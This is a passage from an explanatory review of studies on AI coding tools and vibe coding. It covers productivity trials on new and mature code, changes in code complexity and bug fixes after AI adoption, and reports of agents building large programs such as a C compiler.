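| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The first two rows most resemble vibe coding. But the groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so people keener to learn may have asked more questions.

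The trial is good evidence that people can finish a programming task with AI while understanding less of it, but only indirect evidence about growing projects. The participants were learning a library, not maintaining their own program, and took the quiz immediately. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is far less capable than a current agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people spend less time thinking about what to ask. In a separate study of Anthropic's staff, some employees similarly worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and judge code.

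The illustrator runs into this problem when a client rejects the second invoice numbered 104. She doesn't know how the app assigns numbers, so she types "invoice numbers are wrong, please fix". The agent might reasonably renumber every invoice in order, including hundreds that clients have already paid and filed. It would be much better to ask for a single sequence for the whole business that leaves old invoices unchanged, but she would have to understand the cause to write that prompt.

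### What better models can and can't fix

Several of these problems are limits of particular models, and they are shrinking. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a very long input, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4, a smaller drop. In BOBA, the share of chains completed rose from 39% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% with Claude Opus 5.5. A better agent would probably find the reminder code under its other name and notice what happens when Sam deletes his account.

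Small improvements in reliability also have a large effect over many changes. If the chance of making a change without an error rises from 98% to 99.5%, the chance of making 50 in a row without an error more than doubles, from 36% to 78%. People who run into trouble after 50 changes with one model might be able to make several times as many with the next.

Other problems arise because nobody has decided what the software should do. The illustrator never said whether the bookkeeper may mark invoices as paid, or who keeps the clients if Sam leaves, so a model can't find the answers in the code or her prompt. A better model could notice the gap, ask her about it and perhaps suggest a sensible default, but she would still have to decide. She will face more of these decisions as the software gains features and users.

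Benchmarks measure little of this second kind of problem. BOBA and FeatureArc give the agent a detailed specification for every request and were designed to keep the hidden tests from requiring anything the specification leaves out. Their scores show how often agents fail when someone has already decided what the program should do. A vibe coder often decides this only after seeing what the program does, and may never see the behavior that matters.

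## Does AI speed up work on new code more than on old code?

Probably, but the best evidence comes from early 2025. Data from that time suggest that AI raised programmers' output nearly twice as much in new projects as in mature ones. A trial from the same period found that AI slowed experienced programmers in old codebases they knew well. When some of them took part again with newer tools, they seemed to work faster with AI than without.

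These studies are about AI-assisted programming, not vibe coding, so they can't show how fast a vibe coder would work. They do provide evidence on whether AI helps less with old code.

### METR's 2025 trial on mature code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in open-source projects they regularly worked on. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

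Each developer listed their tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces.

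Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive result means AI slowed people down. The estimate was +19%, so a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could be very small.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Programmers also misjudge their productivity in general. When Denisov-Blanch asked 43 engineers to rank themselves against others, they were off by about 30 percentile points.

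Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size and complexity of the projects contributed to the slowdown, along with unreliable output and knowledge that developers had never written down. Familiarity seemed to matter too, since AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well, where they had less need for a tool to find the code to change.

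The trial included no comparable group working on new code, so it can't show that the age of the projects caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in codebases that a developer doesn't know, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test either situation.

### The February 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

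| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI, so both groups in the later experiment were faster. But both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

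The estimate moved 37 percentage points in AI's favour, from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% speedup among returning developers. Michels and colleagues get this backwards in their review. They write the original slowdown as −19%, compare it with the returning developers' −18%, and conclude that the estimate was "essentially unchanged". The mistake carries over into their conclusion that the measured productivity of experienced developers on mature code has recovered only marginally since the first trial.

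METR doesn't trust the new figures much either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join an experiment that required them to do half of their tasks by hand. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work by hand.

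Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the tenth task from the experiment, it would measure no saving. One participant told METR that they avoided this kind of task.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers ran agents in the background while doing unrelated work and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

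In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how large the bias could be. AI saved 6% of the time across all the developers, 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the biggest gains, which raised the overall saving to 20%. This assumption is deliberately generous, but the estimate could still be too low if people held back tasks unlike any in the data, such as one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%.

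### What programmers say they gain

Programmers themselves report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

Survey respondents also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and their median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher probably wouldn't have bothered, because the dashboard isn't very important to the project.

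There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

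Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, measured a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and many kinds of work, and its respondents estimated value instead of time. But after that trial, a survey alone is weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

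### Stanford's comparison of new and mature projects

*Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), from a Stanford research group, directly compares AI's effect on new and mature projects. It draws on code histories from more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, mostly from private projects. The comparison uses 136 teams at 27 of those companies.

The group needed a measure of output that AI couldn't easily inflate. After one company adopted AI, its engineers submitted 14% more pull requests, but by the group's measure their useful output rose by only 1%. The method works like this:

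1. A panel of 10 to 15 experts independently judges a code change, including how complex and maintainable it is and how long it would take to write.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the panel's judgments from the code itself, since experts can't read millions of changes.
3. The model scores every commit, and the group adds up the functionality that each team delivers over time.
4. The group separates out rework, which means changes to code that someone wrote only recently, because most of it repairs mistakes.

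The model's scores have a correlation above 0.85 with the experts' scores, which means they account for more than 72% of the variation in them. That is good enough to compare large groups, but it doesn't show that the model is equally accurate on AI-written and handwritten code. AI seemed to raise output by 30% to 40%, but the average gain was 15% to 20% after subtracting rework.

The gains differed by type of work, in data up to the first quarter of 2025:

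| | New projects | Mature projects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–35% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 5–10% |

These ranges are approximate. Another slide in the same deck gives 35–40% for simple tasks in new projects and 0–10% for complex tasks in mature ones, and Denisov-Blanch calls them "orientative guidelines".

Using the midpoint of each range, the gain from AI was 15 points smaller in mature projects than in new ones for simple tasks, and 5 points smaller for complex tasks. The gain was also smaller for complex tasks than for simple ones, by 20 points in new projects and 10 in mature ones. Task difficulty therefore mattered at least as much as project maturity, and developers doing simple work in old codebases gained more than those doing complex work in new ones.

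The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maturity, because nobody gave the same tasks to teams with new and old code. Programming languages may explain part of the gap. The group found gains of 10% to 25% in popular languages such as Python and Java, but changes of only −5% to 5% on complex work in less common ones such as COBOL, which is used mainly in old systems. If mature projects used such languages more often than new ones did, that alone would have lowered their gains from AI.

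The data also come entirely from companies. Denisov-Blanch said in the talk that he expects much bigger improvements for people vibe coding something for themselves from scratch, but the data don't cover them.

### More code but few more releases

Programmers can write far more code with AI without finishing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also published as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper covers AI tools from 2022 to early 2026.

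They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A comparison with people working at the same time would have been less reliable, because some of them could have been using AI privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, for agents that a developer supervises as they work, and for agents that work alone:

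| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

A release is a version of a program that developers package for people to use. Agents working alone can't publish releases, so there is no release figure for them.

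The paper's headline figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, are the totals in the last column. They add up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated on different groups of developers, some in 2022 and some in 2025. They are also averages of each person's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total commits worldwide could therefore have risen by much less than 180%.

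People may also adopt a tool just as they get busier, which would make any tool seem to increase output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after people adopted it. Even if busier periods explained all of that rise, most of the 109% increase with supervised agents would remain. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so better models probably caused some of the increase.

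To explain why the gains shrink on the way to a release, Demirer and colleagues treat software as passing through stages. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage also needs work such as reviewing, testing and deciding what belongs together. If an agent writes ten features in a day and the programmer can check only two, the other eight don't reach anyone. In the model, a stage's output grows by this factor:

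growth = [θ × (growth at the previous stage)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the material arriving from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that material can make up for a shortage of human work. When σ is near zero, a stage needs the two in almost fixed proportions; when it is above one, extra code could largely replace human work. Demirer and colleagues got the best fit to the autocomplete results with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

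Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 54% more files at the next stage, compared with a measured 51%. Repeating the calculation for the remaining stages gives 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%.

If AI could write unlimited code instantly but did nothing else, the formula's first term would disappear, and the number of files would rise by only 59%. Releases, the last stage, would rise by 9.4%, hardly more than with autocomplete. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must also help with the stages after the code is written. The model is only approximate, since it has two adjustable numbers fitted to five results and holds the amount of human work fixed.

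The number of new apps has risen as well, but people don't seem to use them much. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Monthly additions to Google's Chrome store more than doubled over a similar period, and those to Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. But the new apps in each store got no more total use in their first three months than earlier ones had. In Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

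Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. They excluded tools such as Replit and Lovable from their developer data because those tools mainly serve non-programmers, but the app stores would include any apps that vibe coders published. Vibe coding could therefore explain part of the rise in new apps, although the data can't separate it from other work.

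### Do the gains shrink on mature code?

Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's gains shrink or reverse on mature code, which, if true, would help explain why studies disagree so much. In a 2022 trial run by GitHub, 95 developers built a small web server from scratch, and those with AI finished about 55% faster. In METR's first trial, developers working on ten-year-old projects were 19% slower when they used AI.

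But the two trials also differed in their tools, tasks and developers, and in who ran them. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It attributes about 36% of the variation between studies to whether they took place in a laboratory, a company or an open-source project, and reports much smaller gains in realistic settings. Realistic settings usually involve older code, but also stricter reviews and vaguer requests.

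The Stanford comparison is better evidence that gains shrink, since it at least separates new projects from mature ones. Some teams got slower, but the average gain was zero or more even for complex work in mature projects, so the results don't support the claim that AI slows work on mature projects on average.

METR's follow-up gives weak evidence against both parts of the conjecture. The returning developers, who had been slower with AI on mature code, were apparently faster with it this time. The new recruits' projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, so Michels and colleagues would expect a bigger gain for them, but they saved 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the returning developers. These results don't refute the conjecture, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily and the two groups differed in other ways.

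The developer's familiarity with the code may matter more than its age. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised output by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable. The developers in METR's original study were highly experienced and knew their codebases extremely well.

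If the slowdown METR measured came from the code's age, AI will be little help to someone who joins a ten-year-old project. But if it came from the developers' familiarity with the code, AI could help the newcomer a lot, because they would otherwise spend days finding out how the code works. A vibe coder is always in the newcomer's position. A slowdown like METR's has no real equivalent for a vibe coder who can't program, because they couldn't do the task without AI and so have no unaided time to compare with.

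Under the bottleneck model, gains may also shrink as a project matures because checking takes up more of the work, even if agents handle old code as well as new code. Suppose a feature takes ten hours in either kind of project. In a new project, writing the code takes eight hours and checking it takes two. In a mature one, writing takes four hours and checking takes six, because existing customers depend on the program. If AI makes writing four times as fast in both and leaves checking unchanged, the feature takes four hours in the new project, a saving of 60%, and seven hours in the mature one, a saving of 30%.

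In early 2025, AI probably helped less on mature code than on new code, and the difference was probably bigger for simple tasks. The evidence that AI slowed work on mature code comes from one group of experts using models that are now very old, and the slowdown didn't hold up when some of them tried newer tools. These studies don't show how big the difference is with the models of late 2026, or whether there still is one.

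### An experiment that could settle it

Michels and colleagues propose giving developers identical tasks in new codebases and in ones five to ten years old, and randomly choosing who may use AI. This would give four average times for each task, with and without AI in both new and old code. If the conjecture is right, AI will save a smaller percentage of the time on the old code.

Researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to measure the gain as a percentage or in hours. Suppose a password reset feature takes four hours by hand in a new app and two with AI, while in an old app it takes ten hours by hand and seven with AI. The saving falls from 50% to 30%, as the conjecture predicts, but rises from two hours to three. A manager deciding where to spend money on AI might care more about the hours.

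Old and new codebases also differ in more than age. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose product has a Ruby core dating from 2012 and newer services in TypeScript, Python and Go. Comparing how much AI speeds up work on this company's old and new code would also mean comparing languages.

One way around this would be to ask for the same feature in the same project at two points in its history, such as six months and ten years after it began. The project should be private, since a model may have seen a public project's later code in training. Only half of the developers should already know the code, to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the code's age. Reviewers should hold every result to the same standard without knowing who used AI, since any time savings could otherwise just reflect lower quality.

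The experiment would also have to prevent developers from holding back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, the problem that spoiled METR's second experiment. Researchers could do this by choosing the tasks themselves. METR is considering fixed tasks, and shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part.

An experiment comparing AI's effect on new and old code would need to be large. METR's second experiment included more than 800 tasks, but its confidence intervals were still 24 and 47 points wide, while the gaps between new and mature projects in the Stanford data were only 5 to 15 points. The difference between two time savings is also harder to measure precisely than either one alone. To learn anything about vibe coding, researchers would also have to add a group of people who only write prompts and never read the code, and measure both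 how long their changes take and how many of them work.

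## What happens to a codebase in the months after AI tools are adopted?

The project usually grows faster for a while and its code becomes more complex. In open-source projects that adopted AI tools in 2024 and 2025, the extra output often faded within months, but the added complexity stayed. Researchers disagree about whether AI-assisted code is worse than handwritten code. Developers seem to change both about equally often, although AI-assisted code may need more bug fixes.

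These findings come from projects run by programmers, so they describe AI-assisted programming with varying amounts of review, not vibe coding.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The typical project had three contributors.

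To separate Cursor's effect from other causes of growth, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change over the same months in similar projects that didn't. Suppose adopters go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500, a factor of 1.5, while the others go from 1,000 to 1,200, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more lines.

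The actual calculation had three steps:

1. For each adopter, the researchers picked up to three projects in the same main language that had seemed about equally likely to adopt Cursor, judging by their age and recent activity.
2. Using only months without Cursor, they fitted a model that predicts a project's output from its usual level, the general trend that month, and features such as its size and number of contributors.
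3. They used the model to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor, and subtracted that from what it did.

This comparison is valid only if the teams that adopted Cursor would otherwise have followed the same trend as the teams that didn't. The two groups' trends did match before adoption, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to start a big new feature, which could change its trend even without the tool.

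In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Lines added rose by an average of 29% over all the months after adoption, while the number of commits hardly changed.

Cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42% and stayed up. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security holes and maintenance problems, rose by 30%. Both figures are totals for the whole codebase, so they can rise simply because there is more code. In a second model that also accounts for a project's growth and its complexity the month before, Cursor added 9% to complexity and had no clear effect on warnings.

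### Did complexity cause the slowdown?

He and colleagues used the second model to estimate how complexity affects later output. With everything else equal, the relationship is roughly:

lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

Under the paper's coefficient of −0.718, doubling a project's complexity cuts the next month's new lines of code by 39%, since 2^(−0.718) is about 0.61. The paper gives the drop as 64.5%, which doesn't follow from that coefficient. For the 42% rise in complexity that the researchers attribute to Cursor, the formula gives a drop of about 22%.

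That loss would matter, but it is too small to explain why the gain disappeared. By the same model, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues agree that debt can't fully explain the decline. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, though people are also more likely to edit settings in a busy month.

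The 42% rise in complexity in the main analysis is less certain than it appears. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeat the analysis with a method that estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averages the results. With this method, complexity falls by 3.8% and warnings by 10.5%, though either change could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the groups were too small to reveal a real effect. But the 95% confidence interval for complexity, calculated from their figures, runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the 42% rise. Both methods show that Cursor led to more lines of code, but only the main analysis shows that it made the code more complex.

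The data end in August 2025. Cursor released its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so the results cover both early agents and simpler editing tools. All of these projects adopted Cursor before the release of the models that Karpathy and Willison credit with making agents reliable.

### Agents that open pull requests

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from 117 that already used one. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance:

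| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

The increase in output can last longer than two months. Projects that had not used an AI editor before were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected six months after their first pull request from an AI agent. In projects that already had an AI editor, output rose briefly and then fell. These projects were also larger and more popular on average, so reviewers may have been the bottleneck.

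Complexity rose in both groups, which supports the main result for Cursor. But among projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

### New developers on code written with AI

Complexity scores are only a stand-in for the thing that matters, which is how hard the code is to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured that more directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and had two phases:

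1. Developers added a search filter to RecipeFinder, a deliberately poor Java application of about 2,000 lines. Some used AI and others didn't.
2. New developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another filter to it, all without AI.

The results don't show that AI leaves code harder to maintain. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code had a median time of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). When the original author habitually used AI, the new developer was an estimated 12% faster, though the plausible range ran from 45% faster to 32% slower.

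The experiment found no sign of harm, but it could have missed moderate harm. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase, but only 75 finished. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers relied on many of them to estimate how long they had worked.

This result looks better for AI than the Cursor study's for several reasons. The original developers were mostly professionals and were told to write code that was "easy to read and maintain". Every solution also had to pass acceptance tests before another developer received it. The most common tool was GitHub Copilot, and nobody handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. Each codebase went through only two changes, too few for technical debt to build up.

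The two studies also measured quality differently. Borg and colleagues used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 averaged over a project's files. CodeScene, the lead author's employer, owns the metric. One participant used AI to add a search filter to the 2,000-line application, which added 10,788 lines and made the codebase more than six times as large. That version still got the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. The study by He and colleagues used totals, which would have risen sharply in this case. AI could therefore leave a project with much more code to maintain, even if each file is as good as before.

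### Data from GitClear and Faros

Companies that sell tools for measuring software teams have published some of the most widely quoted figures. GitClear reports that code duplication has risen and refactoring has fallen as AI assistants have spread. It also analyzed about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023 and found a rise in churn, the share of lines that developers revert or rewrite within two weeks.

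GitClear's data cover a huge amount of code but can't isolate the effect of AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the company compared periods before and after Copilot because it had no better way to identify AI-generated code. Other changes in those years, such as in hiring or working habits, could have contributed to the differences it found.

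Faros reported in May 2026 that developers completed 34% more tasks with AI, while review times and incidents rose steeply. Michels and colleagues cite team data showing a 441% increase in review time, enough to stretch a one-hour review to nearly five and a half hours. The increase could mean that reviewers read more carefully or that changes waited longer in a queue. Either explanation would fit the bottleneck Demirer and colleagues describe, but neither shows that the code is worse.

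Both companies benefit when managers worry about what AI is doing to their code, and so does Appian, which sells a platform for building business software. *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) reports an Appian survey in which 96% of respondents expected AI-built applications to add to their organisation's technical debt. The survey did not measure how much debt those organisations have.

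### How long AI-written code survives

If AI-written code were as disposable as GitClear's churn figures suggest, developers would rewrite it sooner than human-written code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* using 648,959 lines from pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They tracked each line from the day it was added until a later commit changed or deleted it, or the end of 2025.

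They found that developers changed agents' lines of code at a rate about 17% lower than people's. The hazard ratio, which is the rate for agents' lines divided by the rate for people's, was 0.83.

That result gives every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally instead, the difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues show why this choice matters with a hypothetical project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. In this project, 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the pull requests did.

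Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about survival, partly because of choices like this one. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran 88 versions of the analysis. For tools that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, the agents' code survived longer or there was no clear difference in almost every version.

For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines. After the researchers accounted for that, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

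Code written by agents is therefore probably not disposable, at least once a project has accepted it. But survival is a poor measure of quality. A line may last because it is good, because nobody uses the feature it supports, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### Bug fixes and unpaid debt

Knowing why a line of code was changed is more useful than knowing when. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They too found no clear overall difference in how often lines written by agents and by people were changed. But agents' lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

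Projects also did more repair work as agents wrote more of their code. When agents' share of the codebase rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were 8% higher. For a project where 20% of commits are fixes, that would mean an increase to about 21%.

It is plausible, but not settled, that ag -written lines get more bug fixes than human-written ones. Xia and Miller identified fixes mainly from commit messages and the types of file changed. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, so if they write "fix" in their messages more readily than people do, this method would overstate the gap. When Rahman and colleagues repeated this design on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the commits.

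In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined whether projects later fix the problems that AI tools introduce into their code. They scanned the code before and after each of 302,579 commits marked as involving an AI tool, across 6,299 projects. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together these commits introduced 484,366 problems. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables or error handling that hides failures.

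Some problems were more serious. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If projects removed problems at a steady rate, few of the oldest would remain, so projects apparently fix or delete most problems early and leave the rest alone. The comparison is imperfect because the older commits came from different tools and projects than the newer ones.

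AI commits also fixed existing problems. They introduced more than 430,000 code smells and fixed about 7,000 more than that, but they introduced about three security problems for every two they fixed. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human commits, so their results show that AI-assisted projects carry unresolved technical debt, but not whether they carry more than other projects.

### Code that nobody reads

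None of these studies directly compares code that someone read with code that nobody read. Xia and Miller come closest by comparing projects that review different shares of their pull requests. For every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, developers changed lines written by agents about 6% sooner relative to lines written by people.

This is weak evidence that review matters. The estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained 6% of the variation between projects. The outcome also includes changes made for any reason, such as new features. And a lone developer may have read through the code before merging a pull request that had no formal review.

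*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared projects by how much configuration for AI tools they had saved alongside their code. After the projects adopted agents, code complexity rose by 53% in those with little configuration and by 27% in those with more. The configuration may not explain the difference, because a team that writes down its conventions is probably also more careful about what code it accepts.

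Borg and colleagues' reassuring result applies least to vibe coding. The professionals in their study were told to write maintainable code and had to pass tests, and the second developer could read what the first had written. A vibe coder who asks for one search filter and receives 10,788 lines of code would see only that the filter works.

The growth in complexity probably carries over better to vibe coding, and could be larger when nobody reads the code and asks for something simpler. Its effect is harder to predict. Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is for people to understand, and on SlopCodeBench, programs with complexity concentrated in a few large functions were hardly more likely to fail at the next change. A vibe coder might not notice the complexity while the agent can handle it, but it would matter a great deal if the agent got stuck and the owner had to hire a programmer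 to take over.

Repair is a more immediate problem. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, people made more than half of the bug-fix changes to agents' code. The projects Liu and colleagues studied all had at least 100 stars on GitHub, so other programmers were probably looking at the code. A vibe-coded project has nobody to fix bugs unless the owner notices a fault and asks for a fix. The owner would eventually notice a crash like the one in librealsense, but a security hole or an error message that never reaches the screen could remain for as long as the software runs.

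## How have agents built large programs, and what did it take?

In early 2026 Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI each reported that coding agents had written a program of 100,000 lines or more. Engineers wrote little or none of the code and spent their time on the tests, instructions and rules that guided the agents. These programs show that there is no fixed limit of 5,000 or 60,000 lines, but they don't show that someone who only writes prompts and looks at the screen could build anything as large.

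| | C compiler | Web browser | Internal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | OpenAI |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly GPT-5.2 | Codex, at first with GPT-5 |
| Lines | 100,000 | Over 1 million | About 1 million |
| Time | Two weeks | Close to a week | Five months |
| Workforce | 16 agents | Hundreds of agents | Agents under 3, later 7, engineers |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given | Not given |

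All three companies sell coding agents or the models behind them, so they gain from impressive results. Their reports are still useful because the engineers describe at length what went wrong. Anyone can also inspect the source code of the compiler and the browser.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how agents wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch, with no internet access. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted it to be good enough to compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. He settled a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents, which ran in an endless loop:

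1. An agent starts a new session with its own copy of the code and reads the progress notes that earlier sessions left.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed that task, it has to pick a different one.
3. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes the text file.
4. The session ends and a new one begins.

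No agent was in charge, and each usually worked on the next most obvious problem. In nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or 1,400 tokens per line of the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten or twenty tokens, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, commands, and code that agents later replaced.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites for compilers, watched what the agents got wrong, and wrote new tests for those mistakes. He designed the test reports for agents, keeping them to a few lines and putting each error on the same line as its cause so that a text search would find both. A quick option ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

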